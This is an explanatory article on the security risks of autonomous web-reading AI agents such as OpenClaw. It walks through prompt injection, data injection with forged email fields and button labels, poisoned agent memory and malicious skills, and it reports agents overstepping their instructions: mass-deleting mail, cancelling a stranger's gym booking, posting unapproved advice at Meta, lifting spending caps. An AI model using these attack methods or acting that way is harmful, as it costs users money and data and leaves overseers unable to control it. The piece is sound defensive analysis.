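# Autonomous AI agents that act on unvetted web information: risks and safeguards

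## What web-reading agents do, and why they mistake information for orders

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out, in a loop, towards a goal set by a user, such as booking a restaurant, tidying an inbox or repairing code. Much of what the agent reads along the way (web pages, emails, chat messages, shared documents) comes from people the user has never met, and nobody checks it first. Any content that reaches the model is untrusted if someone other than the user or the system's builder could have written it. Untrusted content may be false or out of date, in which case the agent acts on a mistake. It may also contain sentences that look like orders, which language models cannot reliably distinguish from the user's orders. In both cases, the agent may make a payment, delete a file or send a message in the user's name.

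OpenClaw, a free and open-source personal assistant, is a fairly pure example of the type. It runs on its owner's computer, takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Signal, and can work with files, online accounts, a web browser and the command line. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger started it in November 2025. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, traced its names through the code history. The first entry, dated 24 November, describes a WhatsApp relay called Warelay, and by 19 December the project, then called CLAWDIS, was labelled "Personal AI Assistant". It became Clawdbot in January, Moltbot on 27 January after trademark complaints from Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models), and OpenClaw three days later. Articles from that winter use whichever name was current. By mid-February about 196,000 users of the code-sharing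 site GitHub had starred it. Steinberger then joined OpenAI and announced that an independent foundation would look after the project.

When Willison asked his own copy of OpenClaw in February 2026 to list its tools, the list included reading, writing and editing files, running shell commands, searching the web, fetching pages and controlling a browser. Owners add email, calendars and anything else they want it to handle. OpenClaw can also start work on a schedule, without anyone present. The language model is a separate part that the owner chooses, either a commercial model that runs on a company's servers or a smaller one that runs on the owner's machine. Willison thinks "Claw" is becoming the general term for such systems.

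The current generation of OpenClaw dates from 30 August 2026, when the project released version 2026.8.1 as OpenClaw 2.0. The project's announcement, *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, reports 933 contributors, 569 of them new, and over 16,000 code changes, about half of all the changes the project had ever accepted. Much of the work went into easier installation and a rebuilt browser app. ETV Bharat's *OpenClaw 2.0 Released As The Open-Source AI Assistant's Biggest Update Yet* (2026) describes it as ready for a single operator or team, but not for a service that unrelated customers share. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) lists discovery of installed skills and full backups among the October additions. The newest stable version in Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026) is 2026.11.3, released on 10 November. It adds no features, but several of its fixes keep passwords and keys away from programs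 and services that should not have them.

### One request, step by step

In an everyday example from the 2.0 announcement, the brother of an agent's owner messages him to ask which iPad he bought for their father. The answer is in a receipt somewhere in the owner's email. The owner tells the agent that his brother just messaged, and asks it to find the answer and send it to him.

*Agent loop*, part of OpenClaw's technical documentation, describes the stages of such a run. First the software assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives when it chooses its next step. The context contains, in order, OpenClaw's base instructions, descriptions of the available skills (packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that teach the agent a task), background files from the agent's workspace, and the conversation so far, ending with the new request. freeCodeCamp's tutorial *How to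 Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* points out that the model has no access to its history or its capabilities unless the software includes them in the context.

The software sends this text to the model, which produces either a reply in words or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request to do something outside the model, with the name of a tool and the details the tool needs. Here it would be a request to search the mailbox for "iPad". The search has not run yet, since the model has only produced more text.

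OpenClaw's runtime, which is conventional software on the owner's machine, runs the request with the owner's mail login. Suppose the search finds four emails: the shop's receipt, a delivery notice, a newsletter, and a message from a stranger that mentions iPads. The runtime adds their text to the context and calls the model again. The model proposes a second tool call, a message telling the brother which iPad is on the receipt. The runtime sends it and adds a confirmation to the context. On the third pass, the model writes a short reply to the owner and requests no tool, and the run ends.

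Strands Agents' *Agent Loop*, the manual for a general agent-building toolkit, describes the same design as OpenClaw's. The agent reasons, chooses a tool and runs it, then uses the result in its next round of reasoning. Harder tasks take more rounds. By default, OpenClaw lets a single run last up to 48 hours, long enough for hundreds of tool calls that no person watches.

The owner's two-sentence request entered the context once, but every search and every page adds text from outside. After a few passes, that text can easily make up most of what the model has to go on. In the iPad case, the stranger's email is in the context when the model decides whom to write to and what to say.

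### Wrong answers and wrong changes

If a chatbot names the wrong iPad, the user may notice the mistake before anyone else sees it, but an agent may have already sent the wrong name to the user's brother. Such a mistake matters little for an iPad and much more for a bank transfer. An action is consequential if it changes something outside the conversation and is hard or impossible to undo, such as paying, deleting, publishing, changing a security setting, or sending a confidential file. This depends on the action's effect, whatever the tool is called. Even fetching a web page can be consequential, because if the requested address contains private data, the request gives that data to the website's owner.

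An agent's mistake can do more harm than a chatbot's because an agent can change things as well as give answers. In February 2026, Summer Yue asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software summarises a long history to make it fit. By her account, which Willison reproduces, the summary lost her instruction, and the agent started deleting mail without any attacker being involved. If a chatbot without tools had lost the same instruction, Yue would have received a list of suggestions in a slightly wrong format. Instead, she spent three minutes typing orders to stop from her phone while the deletion commands continued, and finally ran to the computer.

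Agents can also harm people who never chose to use one. In August 2026 Willison quoted the output of an OpenClaw agent that was trying to move its user up the waiting list at an Australian gym. The booking site did not check who was cancelling a reservation. The agent tried a cancellation on the person at the top of the list, it went through, and the agent's user moved from fourth place to third. In the TechRadar opinion piece *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, a security consultant points out that when an assistant causes losses inside a company, the people who granted it access bear them.

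### One sequence of tokens

An outsider's text can steer an agent's actions because of how a language model works. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes the model as a next-token model and the agent as a control loop around it. Software cuts text into tokens, usually words or pieces of words, before the model processes it. Given the whole context as a sequence of tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence, and repeats. This process generates tool calls in the same way as any other text.

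That expression doesn't record who wrote which token. The owner's request and the stranger's email are both parts of the same sequence, and both affect the probabilities of what follows. A passage works as an order to the extent that it makes the corresponding tool call more likely. Saying that the model "mistakes" information for an order is therefore a little imprecise, because the model has no stage at which it sorts text into the two kinds.

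Developers use special markers to separate the system's rules, the user's turns and the results of tools, and they train models to give the rules and the user more weight. But the markers are also tokens, and the extra weight is a learned tendency, which can be strong but is never a guarantee. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), takes this view in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post of 8 December 2025. The post treats such training and labelling as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has no such distinction.

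Attackers exploit this gap through prompt injection, a name that dates from 2022 and covers any attack that slips instructions into the text a model processes. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker never talks to the system, but places instructions in content the agent will read, so that it follows them as if its user had given them. In the iPad example, the attacker would be the stranger, and the instructions would be a few lines in the fourth email. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score job applications, and an applicant hides an instruction in a CV for the model to approve it.

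In early 2023, *Not what you've signed up for*, by Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues, introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" and demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat and other systems. Bing Chat could search the web and write answers, but it could not delete a user's emails. The weakness has stayed much the same since then, while agents have gained many more tools that an attacker could misuse.

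Users often want an agent to follow instructions that someone else wrote, so a model trained to disregard all such instructions would fail at some of the tasks they give it. A developer might ask the agent to install a program by following the steps on its web page, or an office worker might ask it to deal with whatever the accounts department wants in today's email. Even the iPad request depends on outside text, because the receipt has to determine what goes into the message to the brother. The agent would therefore need to work out which text the user would want to influence its actions, from the same sequence of tokens in which an attacker is trying to make his own lines look wanted.

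### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Security engineers have seen a similar problem in SQL injection, an attack that is nearly 30 years old. Many websites keep their data in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. Older sites often built a command by pasting a visitor's input, such as a surname, into a line of SQL. A visitor who typed the right punctuation could end the surname early, and the database would read the rest of the input as a further command. A single form field with this flaw can let an attacker copy or alter an entire database.

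Parameterised queries prevent this. The website first sends the database the command with a placeholder for the surname, and the database works out the command's structure. The website then sends the surname separately. Because the structure is already fixed, the database treats the surname as a value, whatever characters it contains. This protection doesn't depend on anyone recognising an attack.

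A language model processes instructions and data in the same computation. It has no earlier step that fixes the structure of the instructions before the data arrives, so there is no point at which to separate the two. David C therefore calls the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection dangerous. It leads experienced web developers to look for an equivalent of the parameterised query, and perhaps to believe a vendor who claims to sell one. Lists of forbidden phrases do not solve the problem either, because the same request can be worded in endless ways.

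SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were already central to many websites but few of those sites had protected themselves. About a decade of break-ins and leaks led to better defaults. In the post, David C also fears a repeat as companies build language models into most of their applications, and this time there is no known fix.

### The confused deputy

David C proposes a different comparison, drawn from Norm Hardy's 1988 computer security paper *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy describes a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run, on a commercial computer shared by many users. The compiler had permission to write in a protected directory because it kept its usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for it to put debugging output in, and one of them named the billing file, which was in the protected directory. The compiler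 overwrote the billing data because it had permission to write to that file, even though the user didn't.

The compiler was a deputy because it acted for others with powers they did not have. It was confused because it used one party's permission to carry out another party's request, without anyone breaking in. An OpenClaw agent with its owner's mail login is in the compiler's position, and a stranger who writes to the owner is in the position of the compiler's user. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan of the security company Ox Security makes a similar point in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, saying that the agent already has the permissions and attackers only need to convince it to use them. Ox Security's figures are consistent with this, though the company sells protection against such attacks. Among the agent skills it flagged as suspicious between July and October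 2026, 26% contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions. None ran code on installation, which is the sort of thing conventional scanners look for.

Hardy's confused deputy, a compiler, can be fixed by having the user supply both a file name and the user's own permission to write to that file. The compiler uses that permission for the debugging output and its own only for the statistics. The billing file is then safe because the user has no permission to write to it. This works because the compiler handles the two requests separately and can attach the right authority to each. A language model, however, produces a single tool call from its entire context. There is no dependable way to trace "send this file" back to the sentence that caused it, so there is no way inside the model to check whose authority is behind it. David C calls this an "inherently confusable deputy".

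The NCSC post recommends that organisations assume a successful injection does as much harm as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools, and judge the tools on that basis. It also recommends relying mainly on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that constrains what the system can do whatever the model produces. David C passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The rule is simple but restrictive. Once the agent has read the stranger's email about iPads, it may do only what the owner would let a stranger do, which presumably excludes writing to the owner's brother. Finally, the post concludes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

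The argument shows that the model supplies no guarantee against prompt injection, but not that attacks succeed often. That has to be measured, and there is some encouraging evidence. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, reports that over 6,000 emails failed to extract a secret from his OpenClaw assistant. People have no equivalent of parameterised queries either, yet most do not comply with every request they receive. David C says only that prompt injection may well never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. The argument also applies only to the model. The runtime that carries out the tool calls is ordinary software and can enforce a boundary.

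### A problem its builders expect to last

On 22 December 2025, two weeks after the NCSC post, OpenAI said much the same about the agent in its Atlas browser, which can view pages, click and type much as its user would. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams and social engineering on the web. OpenAI also concedes that the nature of the problem makes deterministic guarantees difficult. It warns that a successful attack could make the agent forward emails, send payments, or edit or delete files in the cloud.

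The admission deserves some weight, because a company has little to gain from saying that its product has a flaw it does not expect to eliminate. The same post also advertises OpenAI's remedy, and its optimism about that deserves less weight. The company had trained a language model to attack the browser agent, rewarding it when its injections worked against a simulated copy of the agent. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but an email devised by the attacking model led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI then trained the browser agent against the attacks the model had found and released the result to all Atlas users. It expects that repeating this process will make attacks harder and more expensive, and hopes that people will one day trust the agent as they would a capable colleague who knows about security.

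OpenAI and the NCSC agree that the problem will persist, but they draw different conclusions. The NCSC's David C argues that because the model has no firm boundary between information and instructions, developers should limit what the agent can do and in some cases not use a language model at all. OpenAI advises users to restrict the agent's logged-in access and check its confirmation requests, but most of its post is about making the model harder to trick. Its comparison with scams arguably supports the NCSC's approach. Banks have never managed to teach every customer to spot every lie, so they also cap transfers, hold suspicious payments and reverse some of them afterwards, which helps even when a customer believes the scammer.

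## How a web page can turn an agent against its user

### An invented case

Suppose the owner of a small café asks her agent to compare paper cup suppliers and do whatever is needed to get their trade prices. The agent has a browser, access to her email and a way to pay, because she let it renew a subscription last month. An hour later it gives her a sensible comparison, but it has also paid three dollars to someone who isn't a cup supplier.

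The risk starts with the owner's request, which is worded loosely enough to cover a payment. She also left the agent able to pay, though the task only needed reading. Without a payment tool in this run, the agent couldn't have paid anyone, whatever it read later. OpenAI advises users to limit what the agent is logged in to and to give it a specific task, though it concedes that narrow wording makes attacks harder without eliminating the risk.

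Next, the agent searches the web, and the results include the attacker's page, which ranks high because he has filled its code with phrases that buyers search for. If the owner had given the agent a list of firms she already knew, it would never have seen this page, but it also wouldn't have found her a new supplier.

The agent opens the page, which looks to a person like an ordinary price list. Its code also contains a paragraph placed beyond the edge of the screen, saying that trade prices require a small registration fee and explaining how an automated assistant should pay it. The agent's page-reading tool works from the code, so the paragraph enters the agent's context with the rest of the page. A tool that dropped all text a person couldn't see would stop this version of the attack, but the attacker could then move the same sentences into a visible list of questions and answers, where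 a human buyer would probably skim past them.

The model now chooses its next tool call. Its context contains a request to sort out trade prices and a passage saying that trade prices cost three dollars, which together make a payment likely. The attack fails here if the model has been trained to give such passages little weight. Many models would resist it, but the owner can't know in advance whether hers will on this page.

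So far the model has only produced a request to pay. The runtime carries out that request, and it could have refused. Ordinary code can check the recipient against an approved list, or hold the payment until the owner has seen who gets the money. A spending cap won't stop a three-dollar fee, and it offers little protection if the agent can raise it. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) describes a test by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten frontier models bypassed user-set policies to lift spending caps.

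Finally, the owner reads the comparison, where the fee may appear as one routine step among several. An alert from her bank might make her check the charge. If the agent paid in cryptocurrency, she probably can't get the money back.

Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (6 July 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found real sites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes one that posed as the download page for a Python library. Off-screen text gave agents step-by-step instructions for paying a "license fee" of 0.0012 ETH, a few dollars. Amit Banker of Zscaler suspects that the attacker chose a small sum to stay below fraud alerts and agents' usual spending limits.

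Zscaler then gave an agent browsing and payment tools in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and ran it with 26 different models. The agent paid when running on four of them: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount on the page, so nobody has shown that this real attack succeeded outside the test.

### Planted instructions

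The hidden paragraph in the café case is a planted instruction related to the owner's request, since she wanted trade prices. Planted instructions can also be unrelated to what the user asked for. In OpenAI's test of December 2025, the user asked an agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on it, the agent came across the attacker's email, treated the instructions in it as authoritative, and sent a resignation letter on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

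After each draft, the simulator gave the attacking model a full record of how the browser agent had reasoned and acted, and the model could revise its injection several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI doesn't show those reasoning records to outsiders, so a real attacker would have less information. The company reports that its attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, whereas most earlier automated tests had produced a set phrase or a single unwanted tool call. It gives no success rate, so the demonstration shows that such an attack was possible in late 2025 but not how often one would work now.

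The opportunity to practise may explain some of the difference between this result and Irarrázaval's, whose OpenClaw assistant did not reveal its secret despite more than 6,000 hostile emails. He had told the assistant not to reply to emails, so most senders presumably learned nothing from a failed attempt. For a while, the defence also benefited from the assistant reading emails in batches, because a few obvious attacks at the start of a batch made it more suspicious of the rest. He later changed the system to process each email in a fresh context. He used Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had trained to resist prompt injection, and he suspects that a weaker model would have done worse.

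Training of this kind seems to have made planted instructions much less effective, at least the familiar ones. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 followed only 0.2% of 935 planted instructions. The researchers, from Seoul National University, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the company Largosoft, then attacked the same agent in another way and succeeded about half the time.

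### False facts instead of orders

Data injection falsifies a fact the agent relies on without changing its task. It exploits how tools pass information to the model. An email, for example, arrives as a record with labelled fields, such as the sender, subject and body. The email service fills in the sender, so the agent has some reason to trust that field, but anyone can write the body. Punctuation separates the fields.

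A conventional program uses exact rules to read the punctuation that separates the parts of an email, so it never confuses the body with the sender. A language model relies on resemblance, so an attacker can write a body that seems to end halfway down and be followed by a second email from a colleague of the user. The program that fetched the mail still has one email, but the model responds as if there were two. Choi and colleagues found that the imitation needn't be accurate. Models still treated characters as structure when a strict program would have read them as plain text, so the usual protection of marking such characters as harmless helps little.

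The paper sets out the difference from planted instructions in two formulas. Let I be the instructions from the user and the developer, T the data that the tools themselves generate, U the data that outsiders can write, and A the attacker's text, which always sits inside U. A planted instruction works if the model responds roughly as it would if A were part of the instructions:

LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, T, U)

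Data injection works if the model responds roughly as it would if A were part of the trusted data:

LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U)

I is the same on both sides of the second formula, so the agent carries on with its task. It has the right goal and takes reasonable steps given its context, but one of the facts in that context is false. A filter for hidden instructions finds none, and a checker that compares the agent's actions with the user's request finds that they match.

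In the shopping version, the user asks an agent to summarise a product's reviews. A tool converts the page into a list that gives each button a number, and the agent's software keeps its own table matching numbers to buttons. The attacker posts a review containing a fake list entry for a "Read More" button, with the number that belongs to "Buy Now". The attacker can work out that number because the tool numbers the buttons in order. To see more reviews, the model selects "Read More" by its number, and the software looks up that number in its table and clicks "Buy Now".

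This attack worked on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and a browser agent called Nanobrowser. It failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker can't easily guess.

The maintainer version targets coding agents. A developer hits an error that people are discussing on GitHub and tells the agent to apply the fix recommended by the project's maintainer. The developer specifies the maintainer because any stranger can post in the discussion. The attacker posts a comment containing text that looks like a separate comment, with a maintainer's name and role, recommending a command. The agent mistakes this for the maintainer's recommendation and runs the command on the developer's computer. In a related attack, someone submits harmful code to a project with a description that imitates the record of a finished check. The agent reviews the harmless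 code in the fake record and merges the harmful code.

Both attacks worked on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. All three ask for the user's approval before running commands, but they justify the request with the same false claim.

Choi and colleagues first measured how often models misread such data when they only had to answer questions about it. They tested six models: GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. With records such as emails and calendar entries, the attack succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases, depending on the model. With lists of web page elements, the success rate ranged from 33.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to 100% for both GPT models. The researchers then ran a complete agent, on GPT-5.2, through simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Without any added defence, 49.1% of 108 data injections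 succeeded. Most of the added defences left the rate between 22.2% and 50%.

These figures are for 2025 models, all of which have successors, and for an attacker who knows how the agent formats its data. An attacker can find the format in the code of an open-source program like OpenClaw. If the format exists only on a company's servers, the attacker has to get the model to reveal it. Woohyuk Choi, one of the two lead authors, told The Hacker News that his team did this with GPT, Claude and Gemini.

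The team reported its findings to the companies before publication. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged them, and Nanobrowser hadn't replied when the paper came out. Choi said the team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned". As of July 2026, no one had publicly reported an attacker using data injection outside a test.

### Text that outlasts the visit

In the attacks described so far, the harmful text disappears from the context when the session ends. But OpenClaw keeps notes between sessions, so an attacker who can write to them doesn't need the user to return to the page.

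OpenClaw runs on a schedule, every 30 minutes by default, and works through the tasks in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. It also copies that file, along with several others, into the model's base instructions at the start of each new session. McCauley, Schulz and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*, used this in a demonstration for the security company HiddenLayer. A user asked the agent to summarise a web page. Instructions planted in the page led the agent to download and run a script, which added lines to HEARTBEAT.md. From then on, the agent checked the attackers' server for new tasks every half hour and carried them out. One task was to send off the file in which OpenClaw stored the owner's unencrypted passwords and keys for other services.

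The agent never asked for approval, and by default it ran outside any sandbox. Its ability to edit its own instructions was the most awkward part of the design. The attackers' text first reached the model as untrusted web content, which it gives little weight, but by the next session that text was part of the agent's instructions. In a smaller test, a planted instruction altered the agent's memory so that it wrote in capital letters in every later conversation. The owner would notice that at once, but might not notice a changed account number for a supplier.

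HiddenLayer published this on 3 February 2026, almost seven months before OpenClaw 2.0, so it describes the defaults at that time. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory among four ways research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July.

An attacker may be able to mislead an agent with false information alone, without planting any instructions. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an OpenClaw agent reads something false during its scheduled checks. In the version tested, from 24 January 2026, those checks ran in the same session as the user's conversation, so a post the agent had read in the background was still in its context when the user next asked for something. The user had probably never seen the post. If the user then asked the agent to save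 what it had learned that day, the false claim could go into long-term memory without a record of its source.

The researchers built a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and planted posts on it. Some posts recommended a software version with a known security flaw, some promoted a risky financial product, and others discussed academic papers that don't exist. Five agents with different personas, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, read the posts and later received a task on the same subject as the posts.

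Within the same session, the posts misled the agents in up to 61% of cases. Comments that all agreed with a post had more effect than a moderator's name on it, and anyone with a few spare accounts can post such comments. When both cues were present, the posts misled the agent configured as sceptical in 16.7% of cases and the bold one in 61.1%.

Whether a false claim survived into a new session depended heavily on what the user asked the agent to do beforehand. When nobody asked the agent to save anything, it saved none of the planted claims. When the user told it to review the session and save useful findings, it saved 91.1% of them, and in 75.6% of cases it acted on the false claim in a later session. Access to web search lowered the rate of acting on false claims to 42.2%.

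In those runs, the researchers had pointed the agent at the planted post. When they put the post among 19 harmless ones, which is closer to ordinary use, the agent saved the claim in 28.9% of cases and acted on it later in 17.8%, or 11.1% with web search. With five personas and nine scenarios, each average appears to rest on 45 runs, so 17.8% would be eight runs. That sample is large enough to show that the effect persists, but too small to give a precise rate. The researchers also used only one small model, and their posts didn't adapt to the agent. In February, someone proposed a change to OpenClaw that removes uneventful background checks from the session's history. Zhang and colleagues consider this a partial remedy, because the checks would still share a session with the user.

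### Skills and other fetched code

A web page can turn an agent against its user only if the agent treats the page's text as instructions. An agent already treats a skill's text that way, because the owner installs the skill for the agent to follow, and the skill may also include code.

Chang, Narajala and Habler, researchers at the network equipment company Cisco, tested a third-party OpenClaw skill called "What Would Elon Do?" in early 2026. Their scanner reported nine problems, two critical and five of high severity, and Cisco concluded that OpenClaw "fails decisively". The skill directed the agent to send data to a server controlled by the skill's author, with nothing on screen to alert the user. It also contained text instructing the agent to bypass its safety guidelines and send the data without asking.

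Cisco used the test to launch the scanner, which is free but draws on a security product it sells, and named no victim in its post. The most useful finding may be that someone had inflated the skill's popularity until it ranked first in the public repository, so an owner who chose by popularity would have picked it.

Criminals were using the same route at the time. McCauley and colleagues report that several skills on ClawHub, the public repository, instructed OpenClaw to download Atomic Stealer, a program that collects passwords and personal data from Mac computers. The number of people who lost anything through these attacks is unknown.

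### Confirmed cases in 2026

The data injection and memory attacks took place on researchers' own systems. Planted instructions have also done damage outside those systems, in one case through fetched code.

Cline, a programming assistant, used an AI agent with broad privileges to sort bug reports filed on its GitHub page. According to *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026), anyone with a GitHub account could have manipulated the agent with a planted instruction between 21 December 2025 and 9 February 2026, and from there reached the credentials Cline uses to publish its software. Khan made this public on 9 February after getting no response to his reports.

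Eight days later, someone used a stolen credential to publish an altered version of Cline, as Rizwan (2026) confirms on the company's behalf in *Post-mortem*. The only change was an extra step that installed OpenClaw, a powerful agent that users hadn't asked for, on their computers. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to an instruction planted in the title of a bug report. About 4,000 downloads took place in the eight hours before the altered version was removed, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). The step installed the ordinary OpenClaw, but it could have installed any software.

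Bankr is a service whose bot transfers cryptocurrency in response to posts on the social network X. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including the account of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. On 4 May, an attacker posted a message in Morse code, Grok decoded it in a public reply, and Bankr's bot carried out the decoded instruction to transfer funds. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the loss at 3 billion DRB tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000, and the AI Incident Database also lists the case.

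Grok had done something harmless, since people often ask chatbots to decode things. The damage came from the second agent, which treated a public reply from Grok's account as an order from the wallet's owner. The wallet also held a membership token that unlocked larger transfers, and BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* describes the token as a gift that helped the attack. Bankr once had a rule against acting on Grok's replies for this reason, but The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте* explains that nobody carried it over into the latest version of the bot. Bankr's founder said that about 80% of the funds had been returned.

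Later that month Bankr lost money again. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks* (2026) reports that the company confirmed losses from 14 wallets, estimated at $170,000 or more, halted the affected systems and promised full compensation. The cause is less certain. Yu Xian, co-founder of the blockchain security company SlowMist, attributed the losses to the trust between Grok and Bankr's bot, but his 20 May post cites the bot's reply as its source for this.

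## Acting on wrong information when nobody is attacking the agent

An agent can send the wrong payment even when nobody is attacking it. The page it relies on may be out of date, or it may be false, perhaps because a marketer wrote it to influence search engines or AI answers. The agent may also misread a correct page, or assume that its user has allowed something the user never mentioned. Data injection also gives an agent false information, but in that case someone has forged the information to steer the agent.

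### An outdated wiki at Amazon

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). In one of them, shoppers could not check out or access their accounts for six hours. Amazon said that one of the week's incidents involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

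The tool's advice came from Amazon's own wiki rather than a bad website, and it was the engineer who acted on it. But a wiki that colleagues can edit is still untrusted content, and a page that was right when someone wrote it may contain nothing to show that it is wrong now. An engineer who remembers the old system might notice the error, but a model that has only the page probably won't.

Amazon published its account to rebut the Financial Times. It says that no AI-written code was involved in any of the incidents, and it blames a user error that its systems allowed to spread too far. It also calls the cause "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own description of the advice. According to Roytburg, the Financial Times found that an early version of an internal meeting document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and that someone deleted the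 line before the meeting. CNBC reported that a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical systems in an internal note, but Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements. Nobody has shown publicly that the wiki advice caused the six-hour failure, and Amazon doesn't give the date or length of the incident it describes.

### Pages that were never true

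The BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain tested how easily he could get a false claim into AI answers. On his personal website, which gets little traffic, he published a ranking of the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists, citing a contest in South Dakota, and put himself first. He recalls in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours.

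Presumably no other page on the web ranked journalists by hot dogs, so the systems had nothing to weigh his article against. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested a harder case, in which one false page competes with many true ones. The researchers built four fictional webs with 15,476 articles on 77 sites, so that models couldn't know the answers from training. An agent received a question and could search and read almost without limit. In half of the runs, the researchers placed one false article, written for that question, at the top of the first search results and left all the true articles available.

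When a false article was present, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. OpenAI's older o3 fell from 48.4% to 16.7%, and GPT-4o from 27.2% to 3.8%. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. GPT-5 made only slightly more tool calls when the false article was present (an average of 6.61, against 6.45 without it), and the models' stated confidence stayed high.

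OpenAI made all six models in the test and has since released successors. The models were also given a plain prompt, and an agent told to compare sources might do better. The human sample was small. Shah and Ozgur describe top-ranked exposure as a lower bound on vulnerability, which seems too strong. Few marketers get a page written for one exact question into first place, so the drop is probably closer to a bad case than a typical one. The result does establish that access to the truth is not enough for an agent to answer correctly. Several independent articles supported the true claims and usually none supported the false one, but the agents mostly failed to use that difference.

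*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a false passage relevant to the question lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points in every combination of model and task. Filler, irrelevant truths and irrelevant falsehoods changed accuracy by at most 6 points, with one exception. Writing style made little difference, so a filter that looks for sensational or pushy prose would miss many harmful passages.

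### Sound sources, misread

Reports of real incidents rarely include what the agent had read, so misreading is easier to find in tests. Even without the planted article, GPT-5 got about a third of the questions in the synthetic web wrong. Some of those errors may come from bad sources, because Shah and Ozgur designed 43% of the sites to be unreliable. In other cases, GPT-5 seems to have failed to combine the information it found correctly. In one run, it made 162 tool calls to build a timeline of regulations and still got the order of events wrong.

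An incident at Meta in March 2026 may be an example. According to The Information, which saw internal communications and an incident report, an engineer used an in-house agent similar to OpenClaw to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* reports that the colleague then followed the advice. For nearly two hours, employees without authorisation could access sensitive company and user data. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity level and found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

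As at Amazon, the faulty source was internal. Meta's agent gave the advice on Meta's own forum, and an employee made the change that exposed the data. In a statement to The Verge, quoted in Futurism's *Panic Stations*, Meta's spokesperson emphasized the employee's role, saying that the employee knew the answer came from a bot, that a footer labeled it as such, and that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". None of these accounts explains why the advice was wrong. The agent may have misread good documentation, found a bad page, or made something up.

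At both companies, a person could have caught the agent's mistake before it caused damage, but neither did. Having a person in the process only helps if that person checks the agent's claim, and a busy engineer has little reason to check a confident technical answer from a tool that is usually right.

### A permission nobody gave

The Meta agent's second mistake was to publish an answer when the engineer had only asked it to analyse a question. This would have been a mistake even if its advice had been good.

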